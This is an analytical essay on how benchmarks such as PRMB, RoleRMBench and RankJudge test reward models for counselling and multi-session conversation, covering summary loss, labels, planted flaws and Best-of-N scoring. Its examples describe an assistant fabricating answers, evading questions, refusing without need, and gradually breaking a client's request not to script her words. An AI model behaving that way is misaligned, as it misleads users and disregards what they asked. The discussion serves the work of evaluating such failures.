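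Drift is especially easy to lose in a summary because the evidence for it is a sequence of changes across sessions. In the version of the case where the assistant gradually takes over Ines's wording, a summary might reduce the first five sessions to "counsellor and client worked on what to say in meetings". This is accurate, but it makes the sixth session look no different from the earlier ones. The assistant may also keep behaving differently after the summary has removed the evidence of the change, since in the ContextEcho experiments, compaction did not return a model to its usual manner.

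A different summary could make drift easier to see. If each session's entry recorded who wrote the words, a judge could read five short lines in a row instead of searching a hundred turns:

- Session 1: the client will find her own words.
- Session 2: the counsellor suggested a topic.
- Session 3: the counsellor offered an opening phrase.
- Session 4: the counsellor reworded her sentence.
- Session 5: the counsellor drafted a sentence for her to change.

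So progressive summarisation can keep drift visible, but it tends to hide it when the summariser isn't told to record the assistant's conduct, or when it blends the sessions into a single description.

### When the summary is wrong

An omission removes a reason to prefer the better reply, while an error can make the worse reply look better. Suppose a merge wrongly changes "scripts make her more anxious" to "uses scripts when anxious". Candidate B now looks attentive, and candidate A seems to ignore something that helps her. A is still labelled as the better reply, because PRMB's labels come from the original counsellor's reply rather than from the summary. A reward model that reasons perfectly from its prompt would choose B and be marked wrong.

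Such faults limit the score that even an ideal judge can reach. Suppose that 20% of the preference pairs depend on a detail that the summary omits, and nothing else distinguishes the candidates. An ideal judge would have to guess on those pairs and would get half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. If the summary contradicted the detail instead, the judge would get all of those pairs wrong and score 80%.

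Omissions may be much more common than contradictions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to check whether summaries had preserved 269 constraints that people had confirmed were still in force. Sonnet labelled only three as contradicted. It saw only the summary and the constraints, and counted a constraint as preserved if a reader could recover its substance. PRMB's developers could check their summaries the same way, although someone would first have to list the commitments in each case.

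A reward model can't easily compensate for a detail missing from a summary. *CliffCompaction* (2026) observes that when a summary gets most things right, a model treats it as complete and doesn't check the earlier transcript. PRMB's reward models couldn't check it anyway, because it isn't in the prompt.

CliffCompaction keeps word-for-word excerpts instead of summaries, so paraphrasing can't change their meaning. But it discards older excerpts, and after two compactions it retains nothing directly. If it ran at the end of each session, Ines's request would be gone well before session six.

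### Other ways to supply the history

Testers can also provide the full transcript, pad a short conversation with unrelated material, retrieve selected passages, or have a language model simulate the whole conversation.

| Method | What it tests well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive summary | Judgement when the history arrives in condensed form | The summariser may drop or alter the decisive detail |
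| Full transcript | Reading and judging together, with all the original wording | High cost, and failures in reading can look like bad judgement |
| Padded context | The effect of length, because the tester controls it | Unrelated padding contains no gradual development |
| Retrieval | Use of original wording in a short prompt | The search may miss passages, especially when the pattern matters more than any one of them |
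| Simulated conversations | Behaviour that builds on the assistant's own earlier replies | Each run has a different history, and the simulated user may be unrealistic |

Retrieval keeps the original record and selects from it when needed. *In Prospect and Retrospect* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores each topic as a summary together with the dialogue it came from. The system searches the summaries, so it can find a topic quickly and still have the original words. On LongMemEval, it improved accuracy by more than 10% over an assistant without memory management.

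In Wu and colleagues' experiments, retrieval worked on histories of about 1.5 million tokens. GPT-4o reached 72.0% accuracy when given ten turns retrieved with their best index for single turns. It scored only 64.0% when it read a much shorter history in full, even when told to take notes first. But the retrieved turns contained only about 78% of the evidence.

A search can do better than a summary because it starts from a question. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) makes this comparison on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations that average 27 sessions and about 17,000 tokens. In a reward model test, however, the question is hard to choose. Ines's last message is about next Monday and doesn't mention scripts, so a search based on it could easily miss her request. A search based on candidate B would probably find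 the request, but it would also give the reward model a strong hint. PRMB avoids that hint by hiding the candidates from the summariser, but the summariser then can't use them to decide what to keep.

Retrieval also has trouble with change over time. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on emotional support conversations with 18 simulated users, averaging 22 sessions and 13,300 tokens. Retrieved passages improved factual consistency but worked less well for following how a user's state evolved. Retrieving whole sessions captured the changes best, though with some redundancy. This suggests isolated passages would be a poor basis for judging drift.

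Simulated conversations come closest to showing how drift arises, because the assistant has to continue from what it said before. Chen and colleagues include 34 scenarios in which a model talks with a simulated user for about 20 turns. To build a preference pair from these, a tester would have to compare whole conversations or stop one and write two alternative replies. The tester would also have to pay for every simulated session. Tests of long-context judges use padding, which is cheaper and more controlled but cannot produce drift that builds on the assistant's own earlier replies.

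### Judging the same items from transcripts and summaries

The best way to measure how summaries affect PRMB's results would be to run the same items twice, once with the earlier history as a summary and once as a transcript, while keeping the role instruction, latest turns, candidates, labels and order the same. Zhou and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) similarly varies the history, using one prompt for questions about LoCoMo conversations and filling it with either the full transcript or the session summaries. However, its models answer questions rather than choose between replies.

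*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* comes closer by varying how much of the conversation a judge sees. The judge compared replies that a model wrote with and without access to earlier assistant turns. The replies written without those turns did modestly worse on quality when the judge saw the whole conversation, but the two kinds often did about equally well when it saw only the user's messages. The judge may have missed real faults because it lacked the earlier replies, or the full conversation may have biased it towards new replies that resembled the earlier ones. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that a judge's verdict can depend on how much history it sees.

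For PRMB, a tester should count the items on which the result changes as well as comparing the averages. Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 pairs with these results:

| | Right with summary | Wrong with summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with transcript** | 750 | 70 |
| **Wrong with transcript** | 40 | 140 |

Accuracy is 82% with transcripts and 79% with summaries, a difference of 3 points with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. The result differed between the two formats on 110 pairs. On some of the 70 pairs that the reward model judged correctly only with the transcript, the summary probably left out something important. On some of the 40 that it judged correctly only with the summary, it probably missed something in the transcript that the summary made obvious. If the two groups were the same size, the averages would match even with both problems present. A generative judge can also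 change its verdict by chance, so the tester should repeat each condition to see how often that happens.

To confirm the cause, someone could mark the passage that decides each pair and check whether its substance survived in the summary. If lost information explains the 70 pairs, that passage should be missing or altered in most of them. Running several summarisers on the same cases would show how much of the loss is specific to one summariser.

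The experiment also needs a condition with no earlier history. Chen and colleagues found that personalisation depended strongly on memory, while emotional support depended on it less and often relied on general strategies. A reward model might therefore recognise many good counselling replies from the latest turns alone. PRMB's top reward model averaged 75.8% in early sessions and 81.2% in late ones, which could mean that it used the accumulated summary well or that later replies are easier to tell apart for other reasons. If the model's accuracy in session six barely fell without the summary, most session-six items would not test memory of earlier sessions, and replacing the summary with a transcript would probably change little.

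## Choosing the better and worse response in a pair

Pairwise accuracy measures agreement with labels, so it is only as meaningful as the reasons for labeling one reply chosen and the other rejected. Candidate A is better than candidate B because Ines asked the assistant not to write her words for her, which anyone can check in the transcript. Most benchmarks must rely on other reasons. Some use a reference reply, some ask people to compare replies, and some insert a flaw into one of the candidates.

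### A counsellor's reply as the reference

In PRMB, the chosen reply is what the counsellor said next in the source case. Zhou and colleagues got the rejected reply by prompting one of ten language models to write the same client an otherwise good reply with a hidden fault. They wanted faults that only an expert would notice, to imitate the small harms that can build up over a course of therapy.

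The faults are based on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vybíral and colleagues, which sorted clients' negative experiences of psychotherapy into 21 categories in four clusters. Zhou and colleagues spread their faults almost evenly over the 21 categories, so each accounts for 4.4 to 5.4% of those in the pairwise set. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Cluster | Categories | Share of faults | A reply to Ines that would fit |
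|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's misbehaviour | Not listening; not understanding; seeming incompetent; devaluing the client; judging; using the client for the therapist's own benefit; other inappropriate remarks | 33.3% | Hints that staying silent wasted last week's work |
| Hindering relationship | Distance or lack of empathy; insecurity or distrust; confusion or uncertainty; poor personal match | 19.2% | Moves straight to next week without a word about her disappointment |
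| Poor treatment fit | Practical aspects; unmet expectations; lack of fit with the intervention; dissatisfaction with how therapy ends | 18.6% | Sets a breathing exercise, though her problem is what to say |
| Negative impacts of treatment | Too little change; more problems after therapy; fear of the process; loss of motivation or hope; unpleasant feelings in sessions; negative thoughts that therapy arouses | 29.0% | Remarks that some people never get comfortable in meetings |

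Zhou and colleagues then removed replies that were incomplete, off-topic, repetitive, unsafe, or much longer or shorter than the replies in real cases. They also dropped pairs in which the rejected reply was obviously poor, but they don't explain how they measured the gap in quality. They don't report checking that each rejected reply contains the fault specified in its prompt.

The main evidence for the labels comes from three licensed CBT practitioners, who each chose the better reply in 200 randomly sampled pairs, with no ties allowed. Individually, they agreed with the label on 86%, 92% and 94% of the pairs. All three made the same choice on 84%, and the majority agreed with the label on 96%.

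If these percentages are exact, all three practitioners must have preferred the chosen reply in 160 pairs, one must have dissented in 32, and all three must have preferred the rejected reply in 8. Those eight labels are probably wrong. A reward model that always agreed with the majority would therefore score 96% on this sample. The best pairwise accuracy on PRMB is 86.5%, so wrong labels explain only a small part of the models' errors.

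Some of the reference replies have less authority than the phrase "original counsellor" suggests, because they come from the synthetic cases in *DiaCBT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Language models wrote both the client's and the therapist's lines, using real sessions as examples. People then screened the results, kept about 73% of the segments, and reworded stiff lines, especially the therapist's questions. DiaCBT contains 108 cases and PRMB 118, but the PRMB paper doesn't report how many of its cases are synthetic. In the synthetic cases, the label depends on the judgement of the people who screened and edited a model's text, not on what a counsellor chose to say to a client.

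### What PRMB's faults test

The 21 categories describe poor counselling, and few of them require any memory of an earlier session. For example, a reader who has never heard of Ines can tell that a reply to her is judgmental. On a generous reading, five categories could involve the past: not listening, unmet expectations, lack of fit with the intervention, too little change, and dissatisfaction with how therapy ends. Together they make up about 24% of the faults. Even these faults could be visible in the latest turns alone, since a counsellor can fail to listen to what the client has just said.

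A fault from another category could also depend on the history. For example, a reply might devalue Ines by acting as if she had never asked her first question in a meeting, which came up in session three. But the categories do not require faults to depend on the history, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how many pairs depend on an earlier session.

Some categories are also hard to express in one reply because they describe the outcome of a whole course of therapy. For example, a client reports "more problems after therapy" weeks or months later. The model that writes the rejected reply has to predict what a counsellor might say that would eventually cause those problems, and nobody can check the prediction against an outcome.

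Steinbrenner, Lalk and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring negative experiences in psychotherapy using an NLP approach*, used the same 21 categories for a purpose closer to their original one. They collected 28,079 passages in which online forum users described dissatisfaction with their own therapy, grouped the passages into 55 themes, and matched the themes to the categories. Some themes, such as frustration with the healthcare system, fell outside the categories.

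Their review of earlier research also reports that therapists often misjudge how patients react to an intervention, and that patients often hide their dissatisfaction. The practitioners' votes in PRMB's human check are good evidence that other professionals would prefer the chosen reply, but they are therefore weaker evidence that a client would experience the rejected one as harmful.

A reward model that scores high on PRMB can probably recognise subtly poor counselling when much of the context is a summary. But it could reach that score while missing many broken promises.

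### Labels from human comparisons

Role-play has no equivalent of a licensed practitioner's reply, because people want different things from a fictional character. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) therefore relied on human comparisons in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*. They took dialogues from four existing role-play datasets. Some of these already had preference pairs, which they kept, and they used DeepSeek-V3.1 to write alternative replies for the rest.

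Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in natural language processing, then compared the two replies in every pair. They considered seven dimensions of role-play, including role consistency and multi-turn coherence, and five general dimensions, such as helpfulness and correctness. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if the chosen reply was better on at least one dimension and no worse on any other. The annotators recorded which dimension had improved and settled disagreements by majority vote.

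This rule discards most pairs. Of 1,000 initial pairs, an automatic filter removed 287, mostly because of broken context or contradictions, and human review left only 172. The filter seems to have removed few suitable pairs. When three people checked 150 of the pairs it had removed, they found only three that might have been suitable.

The rule produces clear labels but removes trade-offs. Suppose annotators judged candidate A more consistent and candidate B more helpful because it gave Ines something to read out. Neither reply would be at least as good as the other on every dimension, so the pair would be dropped. A reward model is most likely to encourage drift when breaking a promise makes a reply more appealing, and a benchmark built with this rule will contain few such cases.

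Role consistency, in this benchmark, means keeping a character's identity, tone and worldview, even when the user tries to derail it. Multi-turn coherence includes remembering the context and avoiding contradictions, so it overlaps with what earlier sections called consistency. Existing reward models found both difficult:

| Model | Role consistency | Multi-turn coherence |
|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | 80.3% | 82.5% |
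| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 70.4% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.9% | 73.0% |

The differences among the general models mean little. The reported percentages suggest that there were about 71 pairs for role consistency and 63 for multi-turn coherence, and a score of 70% on 71 pairs has a margin of error of about 11 points. A safer conclusion is that these models did better than chance but chose the wrong response in roughly a third of the pairs.

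Ding and colleagues trained RoleRM, a scalar reward model, partly on human rankings. Annotators ranked five replies to each prompt, starting with the best and the worst. Even experienced annotators found it hard to order all five, so when the team rechecked uncertain cases, several experts confirmed only the best and worst replies and discarded the cases they could not settle. RoleRM's lead on the benchmark is probably real, but some of it may reflect the taste of its annotators, who followed much the same criteria as the benchmark. Other users might not share that taste.

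### A planted flaw with a known location

*RankJudge*, from May 2026, uses a language model to write two conversations about the same machine learning paper, biomedical abstract or company filing, with one flaw in one turn of the second. The second conversation is labeled worse without anyone having to compare the two, and the label is correct as long as the model followed its instructions.

There are seven flaws. The examples below transfer them to Ines's case.

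| Flaw | Example | Pairs generated | Pairs retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | The assistant calls silence the main thing that keeps her fear going, and later treats it as a minor factor. | 132 | 88 |
| Evasion | She asks what to do on Monday, and it offers general remarks about confidence. | 165 | 108 |
| Disorganised answer | Its suggestion for Monday is sound but buried in the middle of other details. | 174 | 30 |
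| Fabricated answer | It tells her what her manager thinks of her, which it has no way of knowing. | 180 | 104 |
| Forgotten instruction | It writes her a script after agreeing not to. | 147 | 79 |
| Missing clarification | She mentions "the exercise", and it guesses which of three she means. | 231 | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | It claims not to know what they agreed in session five, although the plan is in the history. | 171 | 140 |

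Self-contradictions and forgotten instructions are failures of consistency. RankJudge uses instructions about content, such as "focus on the limitations", because a judge could easily spot a broken formatting rule. The assistant follows the instruction for several turns before breaking it.

The generator puts the assistant under similar pressure in both conversations of a pair. If only the worse conversation contained an ambiguous question, a judge could learn that ambiguous questions signal a flaw. When the flaw is a fabricated answer, for example, both users ask something that the document doesn't cover, and the assistant admits this in the better conversation but invents an answer in the worse one.

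GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and also ran three checks on them, with the intended labels in its prompt:

1. *Coherence*: could the plan for each conversation produce the intended flaw naturally? This removed 6 of 1,200 pairs.
2. *Adherence*: does the flaw appear in the planned turn and nowhere else, and is the other conversation free of it? This removed 163.
3. *Grounding*: does the document support every factual claim outside the flawed turn? This removed 210.

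That left 821 pairs. The researchers then dropped 118 that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, 17 they had found mislabelled or ambiguous, and the hardest 5% of the rest. The final set has 652 pairs.

They removed the hardest pairs because those were the most likely to have wrong labels. Their evidence comes from an audit in which they inspected 120 pairs themselves and found problems in 17. They could see the intended label and the judges' verdicts, so they were less independent than PRMB's practitioners. The paper is unclear about how they chose the 120 pairs. The main text calls them a random sample, but the appendix describes annotators reviewing pairs that were already suspect. If the sample was random, the audit would imply that about 14% of all pairs had problems before the final cut.

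To get credit, a judge must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. In a three-turn conversation, a judge that guessed all three at random would be right once in 42 attempts, compared with once in two if it only had to pick the conversation. A judge that picks the better conversation for the wrong reason also gets no credit. In one example, gpt-oss-20b identified the better conversation and the flawed turn but labeled an unnecessary refusal "evasion", so it received no credit. Dropping the requirement to name the flaw barely changed the ranking of the 21 judges.

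Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, GPT-5.5 second and Claude Opus 4.7 eleventh. Since GPT-5.5 had written every conversation, the researchers repeated the process with Opus 4.7 as the writer. GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose to third, reversing their order. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first, and the order of the 19 judges that had written neither set was almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.979, where 1 means identical). The second set had only 107 usable pairs, but it is hard to dismiss the pattern that both models ranked higher on the conversations they had written.

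RankJudge's labels are better justified than a general preference, because each one identifies a particular turn. RankJudge also shows that subtle flaws are hard to plant, since only 30 of its 174 disorganised pairs survived. The generator often made the disorganised answer too clear to count as flawed, and when it overcorrected, it tended to lose or distort facts, which is a different flaw. A step of drift would probably be even harder to plant, since each step should look acceptable by itself. The benchmark contains no gradual drift, because every flaw is confined to one turn.

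### Authorship

In many PRMB pairs, a person wrote or edited the chosen reply and a language model wrote the rejected one. A reward model could score well by detecting the difference in style, without detecting the fault in the rejected reply.

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, show how much authorship can affect which response people prefer, even when nobody has deliberately added a fault. They had a fine-tuned Llama 3 model write an alternative to each of a character's 23 scripted lines in a negotiation exercise from a communication training company. Thirty-eight participants chose the line that fitted best, without knowing which one the model had written. Fewer than half preferred the model's line in 20 of the 23 turns.

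The gap between participants' ratings of the human and model lines also grew as the conversation went on, by about 0.03 points per turn in favour of the human lines on a five-point scale of overall quality. The evidence is mixed, because the share of participants who preferred the model's line showed no significant trend. If the gap does widen, a benchmark that compares human replies with model replies could become easier in later sessions for reasons unrelated to memory. This is another possible explanation for why PRMB's top reward model was more accurate in late sessions.

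The experiment is a limited guide to PRMB. Llama 3 is an old model, and a newer one might write better lines. The earlier turns were also human-written, so the scripted line had the advantage of continuing its own author's conversation. PRMB's chosen replies have the same advantage.

Rewriting can hide whether a person or a model wrote a reply. Ding and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 rephrase the human-written replies in RoleRMBench to resemble model output. Annotators disagreed on 14.2% of pairs before the rephrasing, sometimes because the human replies looked less polished, and on 2.8% afterwards. However, a rewrite can change the meaning as well as the style, for example by turning "you could try" into "you should try" in a counselling reply. A reward model may also detect traces of the rewriting that people miss.

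Another remedy is to have the same model write both replies, one with the fault and one without. PRMB's faulty replies already start from a prompt for a good reply, so this would be easy to add. But the benchmark would lose its professional reference, and people would have to confirm that the model's ordinary reply was good enough to be the chosen reply.

Those ordinary replies would also make a useful control. Suppose a reward model scores the counsellor's reply above a model's faulty reply on 85% of prompts, and above the same model's ordinary reply on 80%. Adding the fault has raised the rate by only five points. The counsellor's reply may deserve the higher score, but most of the 85% doesn't depend on the fault.

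A judge may also recognise its own writing, as the swap of generators in RankJudge suggests. Three of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-oss-20b) also wrote rejected replies for PRMB. A judge that favours its own style would lose points there, because its writing appears only among the rejected replies. Drawing replies from ten models reduces this effect. Excluding each judge's own replies from its score would remove it, but the judges would then be scored on slightly different tests.

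### Length, position and isolated differences

Counsellors often keep their replies short. The therapist's lines in DiaCBT average about 23 tokens, roughly one sentence, while a language model asked for a full counselling turn may write a paragraph. PRMB's filter removes extreme differences in length, but if the rejected reply is still longer in 70% of the pairs, a rule that always picks the shorter reply would score 70%. Zhou and colleagues don't report average lengths for the chosen and rejected replies. Reporting that rule's score would take almost no work.

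Matching lengths more closely would remove the clue, but discarding unmatched pairs shrinks the benchmark, and asking a model to write to a fixed length can make its replies unnatural. Length can also be part of the fault. If Ines says one sentence and the assistant replies with five paragraphs of advice, the reply is worse partly because it is long. As a compromise, RankJudge instructs the generator to keep the flawed turn similar in length and tone to the others. Under RoleRM's training guidelines, annotators shouldn't treat length as a sign of quality, but should penalise wordy replies, typically those over about 80 words.

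The effect of presentation order is easier to deal with. RankJudge randomises which conversation comes first. RoleRMBench prompts generative judges in two ways, and in one of them it runs each pair in both orders and counts a changed verdict as a tie. Running both orders doubles the number of judge calls.

A difference can also be so isolated that it reveals the answer. The simplest way to plant a flaw is to copy a good reply and change one sentence. A judge can then find that sentence by comparing the two replies, and only has to decide which version looks worse. If the only difference is that one reply adds "and here are three sentences you can read out", the judge can guess that the addition matters without using the conversation.

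RankJudge deals with this by writing the two conversations separately from matched plans, so the pair has many differences that are meant to be harmless and that a judge must ignore. Some may not be harmless, which is why the pipeline needs its three checks and why almost a third of the pairs failed them. MUSIC's training pairs also differ in many places, but nobody recorded which differences should count.

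Judges can instead score each conversation alone, without comparing the two. RankJudge tested this on 100 pairs. The best judge rated the sound conversations more than four points higher than the flawed ones on a ten-point scale, while the three weakest judges gave scores that differed by less than one point. The ranking of judges was similar to the one from pairwise comparison (a rank correlation of 0.809) but not identical, because a judge can be good at comparing two conversations and poor at scoring one.

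### When several replies are good

Two counsellors might answer Ines differently and both help her. One might return to the plan from session five, and the other might first ask what made this Monday harder than the last. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real therapeutic replies vary and treat the counsellor's reply as a reliable reference point rather than the only right answer.

This matters more when the rejected reply's intended fault is faint or missing from the text, because the pair may then contain two good replies with an arbitrary label. The 32 pairs on which one practitioner dissented could include some of these. The practitioners had to choose a side, so their votes don't show whether a dissenter thought the other reply was better or saw no difference.

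Allowing ties would separate the two. Annotators could also rate each reply as acceptable or not, and the benchmark could keep only pairs with one acceptable reply. Both remedies need more annotation and leave fewer pairs, as RoleRMBench's drop from 1,000 to 172 suggests. The remaining pairs also tend to be easier, because annotators agree most readily about obvious faults. A benchmark could instead keep the contested pairs and report them separately. This would measure how a reward model behaves when experts disagree, but the benchmark couldn't count either choice as an error.

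### A pair that only the history can decide

A test of consistency across sessions works best if neither reply is better in itself. Here are two new replies to Ines's bad news in session six, which differ in a single word or two:

- **Candidate C:** "That must have been disappointing. Let's choose one point for next Monday. I'll write an opening sentence, and then we can look at anything that doesn't sound right."
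- **Candidate D:** "That must have been disappointing. Let's choose one point for next Monday. You write an opening sentence, and then we can look at anything that doesn't sound right."

Both replies are kind, practical and almost equally long, and the same author wrote them. The tester then prepares two versions of the history that differ only in one exchange from session one:

| What Ines asks for in session one | Better reply in session six |
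|---|---|
| She asks the assistant not to write her words for her, because scripts have made her more anxious. The assistant agrees. | D |
| She asks the assistant to draft her first sentences, because she freezes in front of a blank page. The assistant agrees. | C |

Nothing else in either history must determine who writes the sentences. The plan from session five meets this requirement, for example, because it tells Ines to say one sentence anyway but doesn't specify who writes it. Someone should read both transcripts in full to check that she never changes her mind.

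Each reply is right once and wrong once, so always preferring the same reply doesn't help. A reward model that ignores the history might always prefer D, since CBT generally encourages clients to do the work themselves. It would get one of the two items right and score 50%, or zero if the tester gives credit only when both are right.

This design also makes the isolated difference less of a problem. A judge can easily see that the replies differ in who writes the sentence, but can't tell from that alone which is better. The judge does know what to look for, though, which makes reading easier than it would be in real use. A tester could make it harder by wording C and D more differently. Any constant advantage the new wording gave one reply would still help and hurt the reward model equally across the two histories.

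The same pair can test a summariser before any reward model is used. If the summaries of the two histories don't differ on who writes Ines's words, the summariser has lost the detail that determines the label.

The main drawback is the work of writing and checking two histories for every pair. The design also currently tests for a broken instruction rather than drift. To test for drift, the tester could keep the same events and reverse their order. In both versions, Ines says in session one that she wants to rely more on her own words over time.

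| Session | The assistant takes over | The assistant steps back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Suggests a topic | Drafts a sentence |
| 3 | Offers an opening phrase | Rewords her sentence |
| 4 | Rewords her sentence | Offers an opening phrase |
| 5 | Drafts a sentence | Suggests a topic |

In session six, one candidate begins, "I've been doing more of the writing each week," and the other begins, "You've been doing more of the writing each week." Both then ask Ines to write the opening sentence for Monday herself. The first claim is true only if the assistant has been taking over, and the second only if it has been stepping back. All four events occur in both histories, so the reward model has to work out the order of at least two of them to choose correctly. A correct choice shows that the model can follow the change, but it might still give a high score to an assistant that kept writing Ines's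 sentences for her.

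## Best-of-N tests and how to read their scores

A preference pair tests whether a reward model ranks reply A above one worse reply. A model that passes may still rank some other faulty reply above A. A Best-of-N test adds more rejected replies to the same prompt and gives credit only if the model ranks A above all of them.

Suppose an item from Ines's sixth session has candidate A as the winner, and a scalar reward model gives A a score of 2.0. The four rejected replies get these scores:

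| Rejected reply | Score | Does A score higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate B, with three sentences to read out | 0.5 | Yes |
| Hints that staying silent wasted last week's work | −0.3 | Yes |
| Sets a breathing exercise | 1.2 | Yes |
| Returns to the plan from session five, but tells her to practise on Saturday | 2.1 | No |

Scored as four preference pairs, this is 75% correct. Scored as one Best-of-N item, it is wrong.

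### Testing, ranking and sampling

"Best-of-N" has more than one meaning in this literature. In RMB and PRMB, it means picking one labelled winner from a fixed list. In Long-RewardBench, Tang and colleagues use it to mean ranking a whole set of replies, which is much harder. A reward model that always ranked the best of four replies first but ordered the rest at random would score 100% at picking the winner but only 16.7% at ranking the set.

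In Best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies at run time, and the user sees the one that a reward model scores highest. No reply is labelled as the winner and several may be good, so choosing the second best may do little harm. A Best-of-N test does have a labelled winner, and it counts a narrow miss and a terrible choice as equal failures. Adding candidates makes sampling more likely to produce at least one good reply, but it makes the test harder because each extra rejected reply is another chance to fail.

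Enyu Zhou and colleagues, a different group from PRMB's, introduced the best-of-N test in RMB with sampling in mind. They argued that a reward model's job in training is to reward high-quality replies, and that pairwise accuracy doesn't test this directly. Each item has a prompt, a winning reply and two to five losing replies. The winner only needs a higher quality score than the losers in the same item, so one prompt can have different winners in different items.

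With M items, a winner w_i for item i, and losers l_ij, the score is:

Best-of-N accuracy = (1 / M) × Σ Π g(w_i, l_ij), with the product over the losers j and the sum over the items i

The function g is 1 if the reward model ranks the winner above that loser, and 0 otherwise. A single 0 makes the whole product 0. PRMB uses the same formula.

### What guessing earns

A scalar model that scored five replies at random would rank the winner first 20% of the time. Comparing the winner with each loser in turn gives the same result. The winner beats the first loser with probability 1/2. If it does, its score is more likely to be high, so it beats the second with probability 2/3, the third with 3/4 and the fourth with 4/5. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/5.

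A judge that compared the winner with each loser separately, and guessed at random each time, would do much worse. It would have to make four independent guesses correctly, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 6.25%. A random ranking of the whole set is even less likely to be correct when there are more than two replies, because n replies have n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders.

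| Candidates | Winner on top, random scores | Winner on top, separate coin flips | Whole set in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 25% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.25% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Each PRMB item has one winner and four losers, so the row for five candidates applies. PRMB's judges choose directly from the list, so the chance rate is 20% for both judges and scalar models. The PRMB paper calls the format "Best-of-4", which could lead a reader to assume 25%.

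Judges and scalar models have different chance rates on RMB. Judges compare two replies at a time, so random guessing gives them a score between 25% and 3.1%, depending on the length of the list of replies. Random guessing gives scalar models a score between 33.3% and 16.7% on the same items.

A lower score can be better relative to chance, because guessing the right order gets harder as the number of replies grows. On Long-RewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro put two replies in the right order 39.1% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. It put four replies in the right order 8.6% of the time, about twice the 4.2% expected by chance. The low score on two replies may come from unreadable answers, which also pushed pairwise scores below 50%.

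### PRMB's leaderboard

Zhou and colleagues tested nine scalar models and seven generative judges on PRMB. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the leaderboard can't show how well the strongest judges of late 2026 would do.

The scalar model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 has the highest pairwise accuracy, at 86.5%. The judge DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has the highest Best-of-N accuracy, at 73.4%, but ranks ninth in pairwise accuracy. PRMB orders its leaderboard by the average of the two scores, which puts the scalar model first with 76.7% and DeepSeek second with 75.7%.

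Every model scored lower on Best-of-N items than on pairs. The drop averaged 23.3 points, ranging from 4.5 for DeepSeek to 31.0 for internlm2-1.8b-reward. The average drop on RMB's leaderboard is similar, at about 18 points.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that pairwise tests may overestimate how well a reward model would do in realistic counselling. They say the gap is particularly large for generative judges, and suggest that judges struggle to keep their preferences consistent among several distractors. But on their own leaderboard, scalar models fell further on average (25.0 points) than judges did (21.3). Leaving out DeepSeek raises the judges' average drop to 24.0, still slightly below the scalar models'.

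### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Some drop in score is inevitable, because ranking the preferred response above four rejected ones is harder than ranking it above one. To tell whether the drop reflects an additional weakness, a tester needs to know how far the score would fall for a model whose ability stayed the same.

The simplest estimate of a Best-of-N score treats the four comparisons as independent. The top scalar model, with 86.46% pairwise accuracy, would then win all four with probability 0.8646⁴, or 55.9%. It actually scored 67.0%. DeepSeek also did better than its estimate, scoring 73.4% against 36.9%.

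The four comparisons are correlated, however, because they all use the winner's score. If a reward model undervalues the winner, candidate A, because A asks a question instead of giving an answer, A may lose to several replies at once. If the model overvalues A, A beats them all. Errors therefore cluster in the same items, leaving more items without errors than if the comparisons were independent.

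Psychologists have long had a formula for this situation. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, set it out for people choosing one correct option out of m. Each option produces an internal response with some random noise, and the person picks the option with the largest response. Responses to wrong options average 0, responses to the right option average d′, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a correct choice is:

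P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) × Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ(x − d′) is the normal density for a response of x to the right option, and Φ(x) is the probability that a given wrong option produces a response below x. Raising Φ(x) to the power m − 1 gives the probability that every wrong option falls below the same x, so the formula includes the shared error that the independence estimate omits.

The quantity d′ measures ability independently of the number of options. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives an example in which ability stays fixed but accuracy falls from 74% to 64% to 58% as the number of options increases from two to three to four.

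To apply the formula to PRMB, a tester first finds the d′ that gives a model's pairwise accuracy when m is 2. For a pairwise accuracy of 86.46%, d′ is about 1.56. With m equal to 5, the same d′ predicts a Best-of-N accuracy of 67.0%, which is what the model scored. The table gives both estimates for seven of the sixteen models.

| Model | Kind | Pairwise | Best-of-N, predicted from independent errors | Best-of-N, predicted from shared error | Best-of-N, observed |
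|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 86.5% | 55.9% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | Judge | 83.7% | 49.0% | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 83.7% | 49.0% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
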